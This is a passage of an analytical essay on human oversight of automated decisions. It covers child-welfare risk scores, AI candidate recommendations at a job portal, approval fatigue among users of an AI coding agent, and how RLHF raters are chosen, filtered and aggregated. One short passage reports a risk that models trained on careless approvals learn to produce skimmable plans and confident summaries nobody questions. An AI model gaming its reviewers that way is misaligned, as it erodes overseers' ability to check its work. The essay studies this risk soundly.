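The first version of the tool, in use until November 2018, drew on county records of child welfare cases, crime, public behavioural health care and welfare benefits. One of its two models predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency screened the report out. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the agency screened the report in. Staff saw the higher of the two scores or, if a report covered several children, the highest score for any of them. The tool labelled scores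 of 15 and above "high risk".

The tool has never decided alone, so Cheng and colleagues had to calculate the 20-point figure using a hypothetical policy that screened in everyone with a score of 15 or more and screened out everyone else. They chose 15 because the "high risk" label begins there and because roughly as many children would be investigated as under the staff's decisions. They also used recalculated scores, because a technical glitch had produced wrong scores for some reports until December 2017. The hypothetical policy therefore sometimes relies on a score that staff never saw.

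A few days before the paper was due to be presented, the county sent the researchers corrected figures. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with them.

| Who decides | Black and white children screened in, original data | Gap | Black and white children screened in, corrected data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
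| Tool alone (hypothetical), 2016–18 | 71.0% and 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9% and 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% and 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2% and 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% and 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5% and 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but the two policies no longer involve a similar number of investigations. The hypothetical rule would investigate about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. Using the original data, Cheng and colleagues tried every cut-off from 10 to 20 and always found a smaller gap for the staff than for the tool, although the chosen cut-off of 15 produced the tool's second-largest gap.

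The bottom row of the table matters more. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 points afterwards. The staff prevented most of the extra disparity the tool would have caused on its own, but the gap stayed close to its original size.

Staff did so by overruling the hypothetical policy in both directions. In the original data, they went against the rule to screen out 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. The published counts imply that they also screened in about 13% of Black children and 19% of white children whom the rule would have screened out.

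Most of the staff did not describe this as an effort to reduce racial disparity. Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families with long records in public systems too high. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county does not hold. Earlier research suggests that Black families have more contact with public systems on average, so discounting those records would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never considered race. A supervisor called the reduction in disparity "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers did consider race, by making allowance for people who report Black families too readily.

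It is unclear whether the staff's decisions were also more accurate. The tool alone was right more often on the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but the staff were right more often on the corrected data (50.4% to 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any firm claim either way. Both comparisons measured accuracy by later reports and foster care placements, which staff considered poor evidence of abuse. Divorced parents, for example, sometimes report each other repeatedly. The staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, for instance whether there was food in the fridge, rather than what might happen within two years.

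Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) attribute more of the narrowing in racial gaps to the tool in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. Using referrals from 2010 to 2020, the three researchers estimate that its introduction cut the Black–white gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. They dismiss the comparison with a tool that decides alone as "purely theoretical", because nobody designed this tool to work without people.

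Cheng and colleagues examine how staff change the tool's results, while Rittenhouse and colleagues examine how the tool changes staff decisions, so they could both be right. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool was introduced, staff were 6 points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same underlying score. The gap narrowed mainly among high-risk reports, where the tool defaults to an investigation whatever the child's race. The tool probably narrowed the gap in those cases by limiting staff discretion. In other cases, staff used their discretion to limit the tool's effect.

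A randomised experiment in another child protection agency also found some improvement from using a score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that giving workers access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, and suggests that the score led workers to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only about 4% of the children in that agency's system were Black.

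### Recruiters at Jobindex

A 2026 study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, comes closer to Mobley's situation because it covers real vacancies and real recruiters. The recruiters look for suitable people among more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, they have started each search with a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI system. They can choose from the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from the search results.

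Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. Their measure of gender balance is a ratio:

R = P(contacted | woman) / P(contacted | man)

If recruiters contact women and men at the same rate, R is 1. If they contact 10% of the men in the database and 8% of the women, R is 0.8.

| Who chose the candidates | R |
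|---|---|
| AI system alone (hypothetical: Jobindex contacts its top recommendations automatically) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

People and AI together therefore produced a more balanced result than either did alone. Kaya and Bogers think scrutiny is part of the reason. Among vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 for the candidates they saw to 0.783 for those they clicked on and 0.854 for those they contacted. It is less clear why looking at an unbalanced list would improve the search that follows, and Kaya and Bogers can only suggest that the list gave recruiters ideas.

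The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 is the least secure part of the study. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked to fill. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, qualified or not, so a run of vacancies for electricians would lower it even if the recruiters were unbiased. Recruiters may have used the list more often for jobs that suit a larger share of the women in the database.

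Comparing recommendations and choices within the same vacancies avoids that problem. Where recruiters used the list, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates they picked from it had a ratio of 0.791. That is good evidence that their choices corrected some of the system's imbalance, though men still had the advantage in 85% of job categories. The comparison doesn't show that more women got jobs, because Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

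### Where discretion helps

The experiment, the hotline and the job portal differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause, but some of the differences seem more important than others.

The clearest difference between these studies is whether reviewers knew anything that the system did not. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models and their participants the same facts about each applicant. Participants who overruled the model could weigh those facts differently but had no new ones to add, which left a lot of room for personal taste. Hotline staff could learn more from the phone call, such as that a father with a criminal record was in jail and had no contact with the child, or that the caller was a former partner with a grudge.

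De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that hotline staff were less likely to follow the scores affected by the technical glitch, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. They could presumably tell because those scores did not fit what they had heard.

Reviewers also did better when they could do more than accept or reject. Participants in the experiment had only two options. A recruiter at Jobindex who disliked the list could search for other candidates, and those searches produced the most balanced group. A hotline supervisor could send a report back for more information or ask a colleague.

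The timing of the AI system's output may matter too. Hotline caseworkers assess a report before they run the tool, so they already have a view to compare with the score. In the experiment, the grades appeared alongside the applicants. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own.

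Hiding gender probably helped at Jobindex, because recruiters would have found it difficult to favour men or women. The experiment, by contrast, displayed gender and nationality with a grade next to each. But hiding a characteristic cannot be essential, because hotline staff could see each family's race.

Overrides tend to pull results towards the reviewers' own pattern of decisions, which helps only if that pattern is better than the system's. It was better at the hotline and at Jobindex, but apparently not in American bail hearings. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Albright, who found that judges' departures from a risk tool's recommendations left a wider racial gap than the tool alone would have produced, and a wider one than before the judges had the tool.

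Experience seems to affect how independently reviewers judge cases. In a study of a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without it. Of the nine call screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed, at least four had never done the job without the tool. If staff learn to spot bad scores by first doing the job without the tool, that ability may become less common as senior staff leave.

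Other caseworkers barely use the scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. When their decision differed from the score, they explained that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their minds. Staff in Allegheny made the same complaints, which coincided there with a narrower racial gap. But a caseworker who was wrong could give the same reasons, so an agency has to look at the results to tell good overrides from bad ones.

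In all these cases, the person who can overrule the system works for the organisation that uses it. Allegheny County held community meetings about its tool, which a later section covers, but the family named in a report has no say in whether a supervisor overrides the score.

### Automation bias and the users of AI agents

Much of the worry about human oversight concerns automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. Gaudeul and colleagues found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people rejected advice that would have helped them. Neither tendency is universal, and a high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias. Some hotline staff agreed with scores they distrusted because they did not want trouble with the analytics team. Training them further on the limits of AI would not help much, since they already doubted the scores.

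Automation bias is a greater danger when people have a lot to review and most of it is fine. People who use AI agents are usually in this situation. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending data, and may ask the user's permission before some of them. The user is then in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, because the action cannot go ahead without their click. But nobody has appointed or trained them as an overseer, and they are usually busy trying to get something else done.

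Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a particular action. That alone does not show carelessness, because most of the actions are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. They have much more to disagree with in a plan than in a single technical command, because a plan concerns what they want, which they know better than the agent does.

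Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. The fall fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop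 paying attention to what they approve. Most of those clicks did not count as judgements by the test set out at the start.

By June 2026, 62% of users had already opted out of reviewing some of Claude Code's actions. They had either switched off the permission system at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

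That advice runs into a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. Someone who has let an agent write their code for a year may be poorly placed to judge the one change that could bring down a live system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points to early evidence that heavy use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs, and suggests several remedies:

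- users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- organisations plant known errors in an agent's work, to check whether reviewers catch them;
- someone who does not benefit from the output does the reviewing;
- reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

These remedies take time, and users may dislike them. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff rather than to improve reviewing. Some of the remedies resemble what already happens at the Allegheny hotline, where caseworkers assess a report before running the tool and have no stake in the score. A programmer working alone has no colleague to hand the review to.

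Careless approvals could also affect later systems. If a developer trains new models to treat each approval as a sign that the agent did well, the models may get better at producing plans that are easy to skim and confident summaries that nobody questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* presents this as a risk but does not measure it. Developers do already train their models on people's judgements of AI outputs, and they pay many thousands of people for those judgements.

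## Who is recruited to rate AI outputs and whose ratings are discarded

A rater labels or scores AI outputs, usually for pay. Developers use these scores in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with several possible answers and rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers, it estimates the chance that a rater prefers A as

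P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and if A leads by two points, the chance is about 88%. These probabilities are the same whoever the rater is. Developers therefore largely determine whose preferences the chatbot learns when they choose which raters to recruit and which ratings to discard.

### How OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT

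*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, three-quarters were under 35. Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that newer datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people.

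Candidates then took a screening test. OpenAI's researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, political or otherwise likely to upset someone) and about how to rank answers by quality. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each reply out of seven. OpenAI wanted a team that could notice offence to many kinds of people, but it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

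The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and a writing score of six, but they made the final choice subjectively. Every part of the test except the candidates' self-assessment measured candidates against the researchers' judgement.

That judgement was not a very consistent standard. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing two summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The tasks differed, but some researchers might have missed a 75% cut-off themselves. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The researchers also tried leaving out the workers who agreed less, but this did not help.

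Developers have nevertheless kept using agreement to select raters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers explained the task to Scale AI with written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. A later review, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as standard criteria for screening raters.

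OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT suited only the raters it had screened. It hired a second group from the same two companies without giving them the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. They also agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3% against 72.6%), so the test had not produced an unusually like-minded team. But the comparison cannot show what people outside that labour pool would have preferred.

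### The guidelines raters follow

Once hired, raters worked from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote and revised, and they could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user while it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater comparing the same two answers at both stages could therefore choose differently just by following the instructions.

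OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and its researchers suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer.

OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violence or denigrated a protected group. These were easier to answer, but a rater who foresaw some other kind of harm had fewer ways to record it.

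The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', and wrote that they did not claim either group was the right source of preferences.

### What laboratories disclose in 2025 and 2026

Developers now tend to disclose less about their raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has one paragraph on crowd workers in more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic says that workers hired through data work platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards. The paragraph does not give the number of workers, their countries, the screening test, the guidelines or the share of ratings discarded. OpenAI disclosed most of these details for InstructGPT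 in 2022.

Anthropic is not unusual in this. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) scored developers on what they make public and found most or all of them opaque about data labour, among other subjects. In the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. New indicators and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, may explain part of the fall, but some established developers also published less. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4.

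### PRISM: 1,500 people and no guidelines

Researchers outside the main laboratories have shown that a project can record who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to find 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant completed a survey on their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots, some on subjects that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so participants applied their own standards.

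Recruiting through Prolific still restricted who could take part. The platform could supply census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Its workers in other countries were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 country studies to balance the regions. Participants had to speak English, and the final sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

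The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third fell four places in the United States. Some of these differences may come from the topics participants chose, since models also did better on some topics than others.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew 100 people at random, found the model those people rated highest, and calculated how much the wider US sample would like it. Compared with representative groups, all-male groups tended to choose models that the whole sample liked less. All-white groups tended to choose models that the whole sample liked more but that people who were not white liked less. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction could conclude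 that an all-white panel was an improvement. Even the most popular model in the United States was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

### DICES: who drops out when raters are filtered

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked a narrower question, whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The team, mostly from Google, used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations and 123 American raters, recruited by age and ethnicity. All 123 rated each of the 350 conversations, whereas most projects use three to five raters per conversation.

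Projects often plant attention checks, questions with obvious answers, to catch people who are not reading. Aroyo and colleagues looked for carelessness after the work was finished. They flagged raters who were suspiciously fast compared with the others or who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 13 of the 173 raters in one group and 19 of the 123 in the other.

The published counts for the smaller group make it possible to work out whom the filter removed.

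| Raters in the 350-conversation set | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latino | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

The filter removed only 19 raters, so chance could explain much of the difference between ethnic groups. The men may have been less careful, but the filter still reduced their share of the panel from half to 45%.

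Removing raters for disagreement would have been riskier. White raters agreed with one another on the most popular answer more than other groups did, and multiracial raters agreed less, though Latino raters agreed most on a different measure of reliability. A rule against departing too often from the most popular answer would therefore tend to remove more people from some groups than from others, even if they had all read carefully.

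Google's in-house safety experts, who write rating guidelines, also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them, calling 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe and 4% safe that the crowd called unsafe. The experts may have known the company's policies better, or they may have been more cautious than the public. Either way, a project that kept only the raters who agreed with experts would mostly discard people who thought the conversations were safe.

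### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts might still be the better judges where a mistake could be fatal. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts at least agree with one another. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and practising on examples, then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated the limits of what an AI system can do.

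The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between raters or from random error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

The three experts disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these answers lay about 0.60 points from the average of the three, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap is modest, but it counts against the hope that experts would agree more when the stakes are highest.

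Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different ideas of good care. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and passed most answers without such risks. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the user.

These differences were clearest in the scores for stating limits. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist gave a 4. The third gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while the first was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third psychiatrist was applying a strict rule consistently, but many quality filters would treat 332 identical scores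 as a sign of carelessness.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would solve the problem, because long discussion might only pressure experts to conform. That seems too pessimistic for some of the qualities. A guideline stating whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI would probably have removed much of the disagreement about limits. But the psychiatrists' scores would then reflect the view of whoever chose that rule.

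Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their profession. Each of them rated every answer only once, so the study cannot show whether they would give the same scores again.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

The case for discarding more ratings is that some may express no preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same thing happens in AI training.

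The researchers first looked for people who had rated the same text more than once. In PRISM, one participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting and offer of help on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical text at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these, though they acknowledge that this classification involved interpretation.

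They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A single researcher judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, the raters as a group scored one of these reactor prompts 15 points higher than the other, so some of them may have seen a real difference between the two.

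Their most striking result concerns harm scores. Raters with below-average inconsistency (strictly, below the median) scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters and report that filtering out the inconsistent ones flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But here they did not measure inconsistency by asking people twice. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

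inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores

A low value means that someone gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. This may reflect settled views, but it may also mean that the person judges the topic and pays less attention to the request. Suppose one rater scores every prompt about self-harm at around 90, while another gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater will tend to look less consistent, even if both would repeat their scores exactly a week later. The 13-point gap therefore does not establish that unreliable people are more tolerant of harm.

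The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret, because some verdicts change whichever half of the raters a developer removes. In the paper's appendix, the verdict changes on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half does.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, ethnicity, income and politics predicted almost nothing about which raters were inconsistent, and that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Raters across the whole group were inconsistent to varying degrees, so there was no small set of bad raters to remove. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better model. It would probably produce a stricter one, as would keeping only the DICES raters who agreed with Google's experts. A company that wants a cautious chatbot could see either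 filter as quality control because it likes the result.

### Grounds for discarding a rating

A developer has good reason to discard a rating if the rater did not make a judgement. The best evidence comes from how the rater worked, such as answering too quickly to have read the text, missing a question with an obvious answer, or giving the same item very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items to find such contradictions, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Since most people are inconsistent about something, a contradiction is a better reason to drop or discount those ratings than to dismiss the rater.

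Uniform scores are weaker evidence, as the third psychiatrist shows. A developer could ask the rater for a reason before deleting them.

Disagreement with other raters, researchers or experts does not alone justify discarding a rating, unless the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a chatbot named the right capital city. A company that pays people to apply its written policy can also reject ratings that misapply it. But the remaining ratings then reflect the company's judgement, and presenting them as what people prefer would be misleading.

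Whatever rule a developer uses, it can publish how many raters it removed from each group. Aroyo and colleagues published their panel's make-up with and without the 19 removed raters, so outsiders can see that 14 of them were men. Anthropic's system card does not give enough information to make the same check on the company's crowd workers.

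## How ratings are combined and who is outvoted

After deciding which ratings to keep, a developer still needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one label or score. Different rules can produce opposite results from the same ratings.

Suppose ten people rate the harm in a chatbot's answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), and the developer blocks any answer that scores 3 or more. Seven raters give it a 2. The other three, who all belong to the group the answer is about, give it a 5. A majority vote passes the answer, because seven of the ten scores are below the threshold. The mean also passes it, though only just:

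(7 × 2 + 3 × 5) / 10 = 2.9

The developer might instead set up a panel on which each group has half the seats. The panel's score is

(2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5

so the developer blocks the answer.

The mean and the panel differ only in how much weight the objectors have. If their share of the weight is w, the score is 2(1 − w) + 5w, or 2 + 3w, which reaches 3 when w is one third. With equal votes, their share is 0.3, just short of that. If a fourth person had objected, the mean would have been 3.2 and the developer would have blocked the answer, but a majority vote would still have passed it by six to four. Unlike a majority vote, which counts only which side of the threshold people are on, a mean reflects how strongly they object. This also makes a mean easier to manipulate, since the seven could pull the score down to 2.2 by each giving a 1 instead of a 2.

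### From 70–30 to 4,800 to 1

RLHF combines ratings in two steps, when the developer fits the reward model and when it trains the chatbot. The majority gains most of its advantage in the second. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. The best-fitting reward model predicts a 70% chance of A, so if d is the difference between the two rewards, r(A) − r(B), then

0.7 = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

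e^−d = 1/0.7 − 1 = 3/7

d = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

At this point the reward model still reflects the minority's share accurately, but it no longer records who disagreed. The reward difference would also be 0.85 if every rater were undecided and chose A seven times out of ten.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as, called the reference model. Training looks for the model that maximises

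average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence measures how different the two models' probabilities are, and β is the weight of the penalty. In the solution to this problem, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). The odds of A against B are therefore

new odds = starting odds × e^(d/β)

If the starting odds are equal and β is 0.1, this gives

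e^(0.847/0.1) = (7/3)^10 ≈ 4,800

The optimised chatbot favours the majority's answer by about 4,800 to 1, and gives the minority's answer about 0.02% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the answer with the highest reward (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

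A heavier penalty does not necessarily represent the raters better, because it leaves more influence with the reference model. If β were 1 and the starting odds were equal, the chatbot would give A and B in the raters' own proportions, 7 to 3. If the reference model instead gives B 99 times as often as A, then with β at 1 the chatbot still gives B about 42 times as often as A, although most raters prefer A, while with β at 0.1 it gives A about 48 times as often as B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the reference model practically never gives one of the answers. Training then cannot bring that answer back, however many raters like it. Experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B showed such a collapse.

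Perfect optimisation would produce the 4,800 to 1 ratio, but nobody has measured it in a working chatbot. Developers stop training before that point. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once, so it will rarely reproduce any one 70–30 split exactly.

There is also a reasonable case for favouring the majority. If 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a chatbot that always gives A suits 70% of them. One that gave A and B in a 70–30 ratio without knowing who was asking would suit only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Majority rule also helps to remove random error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to such error. The objection to majority rule is stronger when the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

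Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that a developer can control how varied the answers are separately from how close they stay to the reference model. In their tests, a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality worked best, because quality fell when answers became too varied.

When raters compare more than two answers, a majority can lose. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a proof that standard RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A earns 120 points, B earns 140 and C earns 40. B wins, although 60 of the 100 people like A best. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever decides which answers raters compare can therefore affect which one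 wins.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several aggregation rules on real ratings. The 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

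Some of the disagreement was related to raters' gender, politics and race. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, so if 50% of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

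The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small open models. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The label counts below follow from the study's design and its rate of disagreement.

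| How the researchers combined ratings | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged and rounded the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Picked one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and stress that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating provided about three times as many labels, while requiring full agreement left very few. The researchers balanced the amount of data when comparing demographic groups and when comparing training algorithms, but they do not report doing so for this comparison, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data.

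Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it left one label per answer, as majority voting did. An average hides who disagreed, so preserving each person's dissent was not essential. But averaging does let a strong objection move the label. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 5 average 3, while the most common rating is 2. Majority voting did little better in this study than picking one rater, possibly because three people choosing among five ratings often pick three different ones, and the researchers broke these ties at random.

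How ratings were combined seems to have mattered more than who gave them. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between averaging and majority voting was 0.071. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (by 0.242 compared with 0.198), though the yes-or-no version left out everyone who had answered "neutral".

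None of this shows that the outvoted raters would prefer the resulting chatbots. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini to judge toxicity. Two human experts checked its judgements on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time. A chatbot could become less toxic by this measure and still handle a subject in a way that one group dislikes.

### A classifier with an output for every rater

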